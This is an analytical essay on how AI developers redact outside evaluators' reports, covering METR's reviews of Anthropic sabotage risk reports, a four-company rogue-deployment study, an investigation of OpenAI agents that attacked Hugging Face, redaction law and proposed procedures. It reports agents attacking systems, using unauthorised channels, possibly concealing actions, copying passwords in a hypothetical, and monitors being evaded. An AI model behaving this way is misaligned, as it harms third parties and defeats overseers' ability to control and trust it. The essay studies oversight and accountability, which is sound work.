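METR's advice improved the public version in one place. Anthropic had argued, in part, that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, but it had cut the evidence for this. METR recommended adding a summary, and readers of the published report now learn that METR saw an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown between the models, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR added that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were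 the only cuts material to its assessment. Readers therefore know which step of the argument depends on hidden evidence. But METR could not directly verify the estimate, so readers still have to rely on Anthropic for it.

*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a LessWrong forum post, calls the arrangement a great way to publish risk reports without leaking secrets, and suggests that METR's interviews with staff should ease fears that developers lie about their tests. The interviewing was more limited than the post implies, since METR had managed to speak to only one employee by the time it wrote its review.

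METR's written questions achieved more, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, meaning that it had hardly rewarded or penalised what the model wrote while reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. No reader of the public version could have found that mistake. METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

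### Evidence that never had a black box

The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026, had five marked cuts. Much of the private evidence was instead in Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from the reviewers, some of which led them to soften or withdraw a criticism. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records an objection that Anthropic had not explained why the new model was more willing than older ones to help with safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, so readers learn that a good explanation exists but not what it is. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published its answers.

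The review made some private information public. METR disclosed that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, and that an automated check of the model's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had a veto over the review but allowed both disclosures. It got METR to make one change, rewording a minor criticism that revealed too much about how training had differed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR kept its judgement that the two models might differ too much for the older one's good behaviour to be strong evidence about the newer one. Readers know that METR holds this view, but they don't have the information they would need to dispute it.

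A report can also leave out important evidence without redacting anything. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about whether Claude could automate research and development. Anthropic had removed an appendix from the report and marked the gap in the table of contents, but it did not ask METR to comment on any specific cuts. The section relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which it only summarised. According to the summary, none of the 16 believed that the model met the threshold for concern, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

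METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey responses behind that summary. Five of the 16 employees had originally given more worrying answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. Anthropic then told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

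METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests and the model's record in public use. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reader who judged openness by the number of redactions would have seen nothing wrong with this section.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report withheld details of specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring of AI agents, to keep them out of search engines and the training text of future models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a computer security perspective, accepts that reason but still considers the redaction a notable loss of transparency. Readers do know that the weaknesses exist and roughly what they affect.

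The doubtful redaction removed an entire incident. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, criticise the report, and published the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude rated the incident among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. The proposal is sensible, even though a developer's own model is an odd choice of reviewer. Developers could often describe what the model tried to do, how staff noticed and what they changed without naming the systems involved.

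### Four companies in one report

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR commented on arguments that the company had written. METR made its own argument in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust.

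METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve its text, although OpenAI had that right for the evaluation of GPT-5. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits after hearing from them.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. It removed several interesting details that supported its main claims and did not mark where they had been.

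Anonymity protects a company but puts its competitors under suspicion. Suppose a report reveals that one of four companies does not check what its agents do at weekends, but does not name it. Readers can only assign each company a one-in-four chance of being responsible. The company at fault has less reason to fix the problem than if the report had named it, and the other three cannot clear themselves without publishing details of their own monitoring.

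Any company could also leave the project silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. METR names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth got bad results and withdrew, which would make the report too reassuring about the industry. METR disclosed that companies could do this, so readers can allow for the possibility. The option to leave silently may also have persuaded a cautious company to take part, in which case the report contains more than it would have without that option.

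METR was so accommodating because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says openly that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

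That reader is right about the imbalance, but disclosing it makes the report more useful, because people who know that METR avoided comparisons won't mistake their absence for evidence that the four companies are equally careful.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR investigated at OpenAI after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found during six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to it. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Semafor compares the amount of text to about 10,000 novels.

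The two sides agreed on seven questions before the work began:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed in public for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

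OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both matters were out of scope. The investigation also excluded several topics on METR's earlier list, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published its report on the incident on the same day as theirs, and they had not seen it beforehand.

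Within that scope, OpenAI let the investigators describe their terms and could redact any other non-public information. Most of the cuts they mention protected intellectual property. OpenAI removed figures about the length of the transcripts and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. It also removed part of the name one agent had chosen for itself, which the report replaces with the word "big" in brackets. Readers can only guess why OpenAI removed that part.

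The largest visible cut was to the agents' reasoning. The investigators had quoted more than 100 excerpts in their private report to OpenAI, and the company allowed thirty in the public one. Wijk and colleagues chose the thirty they thought most important and paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets and any part they were unsure of with angle brackets. This was careful, because readers always know whether they are reading the agent's words or a human's interpretation. Still, paraphrasing removes ambiguities that were in the original. The investigators were so unsure what one excerpt meant that they left it out to avoid a false impression of precision. If it had been quoted, readers could have tried to interpret it themselves.

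Another redaction made an estimate harder to check. Some agents' records had gaps because their software environments had reset. The investigators first calculated that 7.5% of activity was missing, but they thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons, along with the method for estimating how long the resets had lasted. However, the investigators had also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and the results were consistent with the lower figure. A second method that the company has no reason to redact can thus make up for a redaction in the first.

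### What a redaction summary statement certifies

METR placed a redaction summary statement at the top of both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report, saying that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the text notes. Wijk and colleagues explain that, for their statement, they and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. They then used the statement to tell readers whether there were any important redactions that the two sides could not agree how to describe.

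The statement therefore rules out only cuts that are both important and undisclosed. A company may still have made many unimportant cuts that nobody mentions, or important ones that the text acknowledges. A report with a clean statement may therefore be far from complete, and a reader who wants to know how much is missing has to look through the footnotes.

Importance here also means importance to METR's conclusions. A detail that doesn't affect whether agents could start a rogue deployment might matter a great deal to a bank deciding which of the four companies to buy from. The bank cannot tell from the statement whether METR left out such a detail.

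The statement about redactions does not cover questions that were out of scope. If OpenAI had let the investigators study how training produced the agents' behaviour and then deleted the findings, METR would have had to tell readers or qualify its statement. OpenAI instead excluded the subject at the start, so there were no findings to delete. A company that expects an awkward answer is therefore better off narrowing the questions than censoring the report. Readers can guard against this only if the evaluator publishes the list of exclusions, as this team did in detail.

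The statement also does not cover evidence that the evaluator never received. At the end of their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. They suspected that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later checked and put the share at about 30%. If they had published then, they could truthfully have attached the same statement. Instead, they listed the gap as a limitation in their draft. OpenAI responded by inviting them back and supplying about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. By the end, they believed they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

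Anthropic's experience also suggests that it is worth requesting complete records. The company had searched its transcripts for cases in which Claude reached the internet during security tests, but it missed a set of them. It noticed the omission in August 2026 while collecting transcripts to share with METR, before METR had read any, and found a fourth incident in the missed set.

Finally, companies can influence a report without redacting anything. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their drafts in response to feedback from OpenAI. Some of those changes probably made a complicated report easier to understand. But emphasis largely determines what journalists and officials take from a long document, and readers can't see what the earlier drafts emphasised.

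### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics thought the Hugging Face investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI had more control over it than an airline would be allowed over an air crash investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, its agreement was needed on the questions, and it could delete non-public information and decline to invite the same people next time. It also got good publicity from letting outsiders in.

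The critics also objected to the methods. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI paid for the computing, which would have cost about $400,000.

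One critic argued that the team should have withdrawn publicly when it learned that important events fell outside the agreed dates. Withdrawing would have embarrassed OpenAI and perhaps won better terms for the next investigators, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account of the incident. A threat to withdraw is useful mainly before an evaluator signs, when the company still needs someone to agree to its terms.

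METR concedes part of the criticism. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their answers to the seven questions. They also point out that OpenAI shared more than it had first planned and that its staff answered questions readily during a busy period.

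The critics are right that the report can't be treated as an independent verdict on OpenAI. It contains no judgement on whether the company was negligent or has fixed the problem, so METR's involvement shouldn't reassure readers on either point. On narrower questions, the report deserves considerable trust. Its finding that about 700 agents joined the attack was unflattering to OpenAI, and the company did not remove it. An evaluator's dependence on future access should worry readers most where the report leaves something out or is mild in its criticism.

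### What a report on chemical or biological tests must keep

Companies have the best reason to redact reports about chemical or biological weapons, because the details could endanger the public. Readers of these reports therefore particularly need to know what should be left in. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of excellent reporting. They wrote it because developers' reports often lacked the information a third party would need to vouch for the quality of a test.

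The standard is meant for benchmark tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, not for laboratory trials with human volunteers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the standard with company reports that came out before it did, so any gaps show the companies' usual practice, not a refusal to comply.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says disclosure should help readers interpret the results correctly, use them in deployment decisions, judge the test's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. According to a summary by AISI, the institute wants evaluators to state their aims and methods but withhold hazardous test questions and details of jailbreaks. Of these purposes, only repeating the test normally requires the withheld material.

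Much of what readers need for the other purposes, such as the number of questions asked, contains no chemistry or biology. If a model gets 60% of 40 questions right, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. With 400 questions, it is about 5. A reader can work out the margin from the score and the number of questions, neither of which helps an attacker.

A redacted report should also still state which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had at each question and what tools it could use. Without these facts, readers can't rule out that a low score might only mean the model refused to answer. If the report compares the model with human experts, readers need to know how many experts there were, what they specialised in and how much time they had. They also need any threshold that the developer set in advance, because otherwise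 the developer can decide that a score is acceptable after seeing it.

The elicitation method is harder to redact. Readers need to know that an evaluator retrained the model and roughly how much effort this took, since a result that needs a week of expert work is less alarming than one that needs a single prompt. The report can omit the questions, the model's answers and the training recipe, and include a harmless sample question to show the style and difficulty of the test.

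Evaluators can also publish separately from the developer. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before release, has published its own reports on some of them, including GPT-5.5, and plans to continue when this would help transparency. Readers can then compare the developer's summary with the tester's report and may find facts in one that are missing from the other.

### One finding redacted three ways

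An invented example shows how quickly redaction can leave readers unable to check a finding. An evaluator gives an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The model answers 88 correctly (44%) when simply asked, and 124 (62%) after a week of extra training. Twenty virologists averaged 40% on the same questions. The developer's policy, written in advance, requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 50%. The evaluator concludes that the model has crossed this threshold but the risk is acceptable if the developer adds those safeguards.

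| Redaction (invented example) | What readers see | What they can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Light | All the numbers, the threshold and an outline of the method, without the questions, answers or training recipe | The margins of error, the comparison with virologists, and how far the result depends on extra training |
| Moderate | The model outperformed virologists and crossed the developer's threshold | Whether the developer then added the safeguards its policy requires |
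| Heavy | The evaluator considers the risk acceptable | Who signed the report, and whether later events contradict it |

After light redaction, a sceptical reader can still disagree with the evaluator. The margin of error is about 7 points on both the 62% and 44% scores, so the trained model is clearly above the threshold and the untrained model is probably below it. The reader could argue that the threshold should apply only to what an ordinary user can do, or that 20 virologists are too few for a fair comparison. But they have to trust that the questions were good and the marking was fair. A second evaluator with access to the private material could check both.

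Moderate redaction leaves a conclusion that people can act on. A journalist could ask the developer whether it had added the safeguards, and a regulator could demand proof. But outsiders can't tell whether the model scored 51% or 95%, or whether that result took a week of work or a single question. Giving the score as a range, such as 60–70%, would restore much of this information while revealing little more. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the full results, so that nobody could alter the figures unnoticed before a later release.

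After heavy redaction, readers no longer know that the model crossed the developer's threshold or that the verdict depends on new safeguards, so they cannot check whether the developer added them. If the developer marked the missing score, comparison and threshold as cuts made for public safety, the evaluator could still truthfully attach the same clean redaction summary statement as on the lightly redacted version. Yet the public would have learned what it most needed to know from one more sentence, with no virology in it, disclosing that the model had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

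## Who should decide what is cut?

In most cases so far, the developer decided which facts to remove from a report, and the evaluator could at most tell readers that something had been removed. Somebody has to make these decisions, since hardly anyone wants evaluators to publish a working recipe for a weapon. It could be the developer, the evaluator, a government regulator, or a neutral reviewer who reads disputed passages under a promise of secrecy. Ideally, the decision-maker would know how much harm a passage could do and would gain nothing from misjudging it, but none of these candidates fully meets both conditions.

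### Developers and evaluators

A developer knows its own secrets best. It can tell which details competitors already have, which flaws its engineers have fixed and what it is about to release. But it suffers much more from cutting too little than from cutting too much, because a rival may copy methods that are left in, while readers can't see what they are missing. A developer that is unsure about a passage will therefore tend to remove it, even if it has nothing to hide, and under most of the known contracts nobody can overrule it.

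When a company cuts findings, much of the harm falls on people outside it. In its November study of research at Anthropic, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Outside experts could have contributed most on this kind of evidence. Anthropic had to weigh a loss to itself against a benefit to outsiders, and few companies could do that impartially.

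The best argument for letting the developer decide is that evaluators see its secrets only with its permission, and it would show them less if it lost control over publication. Developers also don't always cut what they would prefer to hide. For example, Anthropic let METR publish METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

An evaluator knows best which facts its conclusion depends on, but it often can't tell which of them would help a rival developer. It may cut too little, because a striking finding attracts attention and donations, while the developer bears most of the loss if a secret gets out. It may also cut too much, to keep the developer happy and get access to the next model. Outside funding only partly solves this second problem. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026,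 so it can do without developers' fees, but no donor can give it access to an unreleased model. If an evaluator had the final say, only a court could overrule it, and usually only after publication.

Giving every evaluator the final say also creates what Bostrom and his fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If five evaluators independently discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

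If everyone must consent before a report is published, each additional party makes a dangerous leak less likely, but also makes it more likely that somebody will suppress something the public should know. For example, if five parties must approve a harmless finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the finding has a 41% chance of being blocked.

### Regulators and neutral reviewers

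A regulator can compare reports from several companies, and it may have intelligence about who would misuse a finding. But officials are likely to favour secrecy, because they will probably be blamed if a published detail leads to an attack, but seldom if publishing a withheld one would have prevented harm. A regulator that had allowed a model onto the market would also share the developer's embarrassment if the model proved dangerous. Courts can overrule a regulator and legislators can change its powers, though both are slow. Politicians can also silence an agency quickly, as the halt to CAISI's reports showed.

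A regulator would be less dangerous if it could order a developer to permit publication but could not forbid publication. It could then correct excessive cuts without becoming a censor and would avoid the constitutional objections to a ban.

A neutral reviewer might be a retired judge with a scientific adviser, or a small panel. The reviewer would know only what the developer and the researchers disclosed, though each would have a reason to point out what the other had left out. The reviewer would gain little from cutting too much or too little as long as neither side controlled the reviewer's pay or reappointment. If developers paid for each case and chose who heard it, reviewers would have good reason to please them. The contract would determine whether anyone could overrule the reviewer.

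The US government has a similar arrangement for its own secrets. If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several parts of the government. The panel has released all or part of most documents it has considered. This suggests that the first official to decide often withholds more than necessary, and that even a panel of insiders will correct some of the excess. It doesn't show that agencies are usually wrong, because people probably appeal against the least convincing refusals.

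The public would still have to accept a secret judgement about a passage it could not read. Cotra objects to relying on opaque judgement because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. Her objection would be very strong if the reviewer had to decide whether a model was safe, but weaker if the reviewer decided only whether a passage would reveal a trade secret, since courts have long experience with that question. Deciding whether a passage would help someone make a biological weapon is harder, and competent biologists might disagree.

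Each extra copy of a sensitive report also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near-misses. A small reviewing office might have weaker defences than METR, so it would be safer for reviewers to read the most hazardous passages on secure premises and keep no copies.

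### What the law lets developers remove

California, New York and the European Union have rules about redaction, mostly for documents that developers publish themselves. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost identical redaction rules. The European rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of a 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

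| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may remove | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law | Whatever would undermine safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
| What it must tell readers about the cuts | Their "character and justification", as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | Nothing specific |
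| Who sees the full version | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office, except where national security law prevents this |
| Whether the rule covers an evaluator's own report | No | Partly, through a limit on how long companies can delay some evaluators |

Under the American list, a developer can't lawfully cut a passage from one of these documents just because it is embarrassing. But the list includes trade secrets, which are a broad category. American law generally protects any information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November study might qualify as trade secrets.

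Developers may seldom need to redact anything, because the two state laws require them to publish only summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without disclosing the omission. It must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to publish their reports.

California and New York both prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary that concealed an evaluator's alarming result might break this rule. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million in New York after the first. But the attorney general would first have to learn about the missing result, and the evaluator may have promised not to disclose it.

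California does more to help employees in this position. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. It forbids contracts that prevent them from warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law does not extend this protection to outside evaluators who do the same work under contract. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only the reports that developers send.

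A separate federal law from 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, from trade secret claims when they confidentially report a suspected legal violation to an official. The law may help an evaluator speak to the attorney general, but it does not protect them if they tell the public.

New York originally planned to let officials see more. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a version that gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols. That version also required an annual independent audit and a published summary of it, which could contain "appropriate redactions". S. 8828 repealed and replaced that text. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education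 (RAISE) Act* (2026), and its transparency rules contain no equivalent audit. The state therefore dropped a requirement to publish a summary of an outsider's findings.

California and New York will still receive confidential information from the largest developers, including regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The public can't obtain these through a records request. California will start publishing combined, anonymous information about serious incidents in 2027, and New York will in 2028. This might show that incidents are becoming more common, but a customer could not use it to choose between two companies.

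SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, an exception that could matter more as the federal government becomes involved in testing. If agreements under the White House's unpublished framework count as contracts and include secrecy clauses, a company and a federal agency could agree to withhold something that California would otherwise require the company to publish. Congress could also override the state laws. Frontier AI bills were pending there in early December 2026, but none had become law. For publication, the most important provision in any of these bills would be a limit on what a developer can put in an evaluator's contract, which neither state law imposes.

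### Evaluators' rights under the European code

Under the European code, signatories give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each model, while the public gets summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office can therefore check a company's reasoning, but it can't simply publish what the summaries leave out, because it must keep trade secrets confidential.

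Unlike the state laws, the code also addresses publication by outsiders. After releasing a model, a signatory must give suitable independent evaluators free access to it. The company promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and meet other conditions, such as not deliberately endangering public safety or misusing people's data.

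That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. A company would therefore have about six weeks to deal with an embarrassing finding, and potentially much longer if the finding is dangerous. But the company itself decides, at least at first, whether its case is exceptional. An evaluator who disagreed could complain to the AI Office, but the code provides no quick way to appeal.

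The 30-day limit also gives little protection to an evaluator who tests an unreleased model under an NDA. Signatories must send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The code therefore best protects people who test a model after its release, when companies have less to hide. It doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, such as Meta.

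### What evaluators and auditors propose

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the auditor's full report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. The company would have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, evaluators that depend on companies for access.

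Sending the full report to the board would make it harder for a company's managers to ignore a bad finding. But directors have a duty to the company and may want secrecy as much as the managers do. The paper's summary also proposes that "auditors and companies" publish the shorter version, but it does not specify which of them decides if they disagree about a cut.

It does suggest ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. A new "auditor of auditors" would oversee the profession and could withdraw accreditation. This body could read the uncut report and check whether the auditor had described the cuts honestly. It would be better at catching auditors who helped a company hide something than at helping auditors who wanted to publish but couldn't.

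The paper takes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, as its model. Under an unusual secrecy rule, the board keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems, but a firm that does so can keep its clients from ever learning what was wrong.

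METR has made its demands more explicit over time. In 2025 it let OpenAI approve a whole report. For its 2026 study of four companies, it negotiated terms without such an approval clause. METR called this a meaningful improvement but conceded that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. In October 2026 it published a general approach to risk assessment, which it followed in both November reports. Under this approach, the developer remains in charge of the facts, but METR insists on telling readers about important gaps. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had accepted a veto over their October review, expected different terms in future.

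On July 28, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents and sharing the findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

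Publishing in two stages would also help with redaction. A short early report on what the agents did would contain few training secrets, so the evaluator could release it before disagreements about the rest were settled. The longer report would cause more disputes because it would explain how training produced the behaviour, which a developer would want to keep from its competitors.

The AI Evaluator Forum has taken a collective approach. Besides its open letter on embedded evaluators, it has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator who refuses a bad contract alone may just lose the work to someone else, but if most competent evaluators refuse the same terms, the developer has to improve them or do without a credible report. How well the standard works therefore depends on how many evaluators follow it,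 and a large consultancy with other business to protect might not.

### Putting the parts together

These rules and proposals could work together, because each deals with a different way of abusing the power to cut. A narrow list of removable facts, fixed in advance, stops a developer from inventing a reason for a cut after seeing the results. The list could start with the hazardous test questions and jailbreak details mentioned in AISI's summary of the Canadian institute's advice. A developer would want to add customer data and the technical details of its models.

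The developer should explain each cut in writing, as California requires for cuts to the developer's own documents. A convincing explanation is easy to write when the danger is real but harder when the material is merely awkward, particularly if an outsider may later read the explanation.

Each cut should also have an expiry date or a condition that ends it, because otherwise a developer has no reason to look at an old cut again. American officials already have to set such a date or event when they classify a document. A developer might keep a flaw secret until it had fixed it, and a training method secret for two years, but instructions for a weapon would need no expiry date.

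A regulator should hold a copy of the uncut report, or at least be able to demand one. Otherwise, only the two organisations that negotiated the public version can check it. For the most dangerous material, the regulator could hold only a hash and a record of where the original is kept, which would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen.

If the developer and the evaluator disagreed about a cut, either could appeal to a neutral reviewer, who would have a few weeks to decide. During the appeal, the evaluator could publish everything except the disputed passage. Keeping that passage private favours the developer, but the short deadline limits the advantage.

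Finally, the evaluator should always have the right, even after the contract ends, to announce that the developer has blocked a report or removed something important from one. This announcement resembles a redaction summary statement, but the evaluator could make it even if no report were published. Readers could then distinguish a suppressed evaluation from one that never took place. The announcement would not have to describe the finding. A developer worried that the public would assume the worst could avoid this by allowing publication.

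### A hazardous finding

Suppose an evaluator finds a short prompt that gets a hosted model to give correct instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The prompt works in 3 of 20 attempts. The developer asks the evaluator to remove the prompt, the instructions, the name of the virus and the success rate.

The evaluator readily agrees to remove the prompt and the instructions, which the list covers. She also accepts that naming the virus might draw attention to a promising method. But she wants to publish the success rate, because readers need to know that the safeguards failed and roughly how often. The developer argues that the figure would encourage attackers to keep trying, so the question goes to a reviewer advised by a biologist.

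The reviewer might delay the figure until the developer had fixed the flaw, but would probably allow it then. The public would learn straight away that the safeguards had a serious weakness. The prompt could appear later if it no longer worked on any major model, but the instructions would never be published. If the reviewer could not decide whether a detail was dangerous, the reviewer should leave it out, because publishing a dangerous detail could kill many people.

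The developer alone would probably have made most of the same cuts. The procedure adds the success rate, a time limit and a check by someone else. For a finding like this, the developer's interest and the public's mostly coincide, so who decides matters less than it first appears.

### An embarrassing finding

Suppose the evaluator discovers that staff switched off the monitoring of the company's AI agents for 11 days to free computing power before a launch. During that time, an agent copied passwords it had no permission to use. The company has since restored the monitoring and changed the passwords. It wants to remove the whole passage for cybersecurity reasons.

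If the developer had to approve the full text, it could refuse or not reply. Under a narrow list of permitted cuts, it would have to explain in writing how attackers could exploit a gap that it had already closed. The monitoring system's name might be worth hiding, but not the fact that somebody switched the system off. A reviewer could decide this without much technical knowledge, and the passage would be published a few weeks late without the name.

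That delay could still push the report past the launch. The evaluator's notice would therefore matter most in the first few days, when she could say that the company was disputing a passage about its monitoring. Customers could then ask questions before buying.

Some findings are both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the developer. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A detailed account of them could help a badly behaved agent evade the system, and it would also reflect poorly on OpenAI. The developer should have time to fix the vulnerabilities, but once it has done so, the security reason for secrecy would largely disappear.

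No procedure for cuts would help if the developer had excluded its monitoring from the evaluation, as OpenAI excluded its safeguards from the Hugging Face investigation. People outside the contract sometimes provide the missing information. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face analyzed the attack itself and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had its own records because it was the victim. But when an incident stays inside the developer's systems, there may be no outside victim to report it.

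Developers could adopt all of this voluntarily, but they could also abandon it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but argues they fall short of what its chief executive pledged two months earlier. Legislators could make the most important part binding without designing a whole system. California could extend its protection for employees to outside evaluators and forbid contracts that stop an evaluator from telling the public that a developer has blocked or cut a report. Neither change would help anyone build a weapon or force a company to reveal a trade secret.
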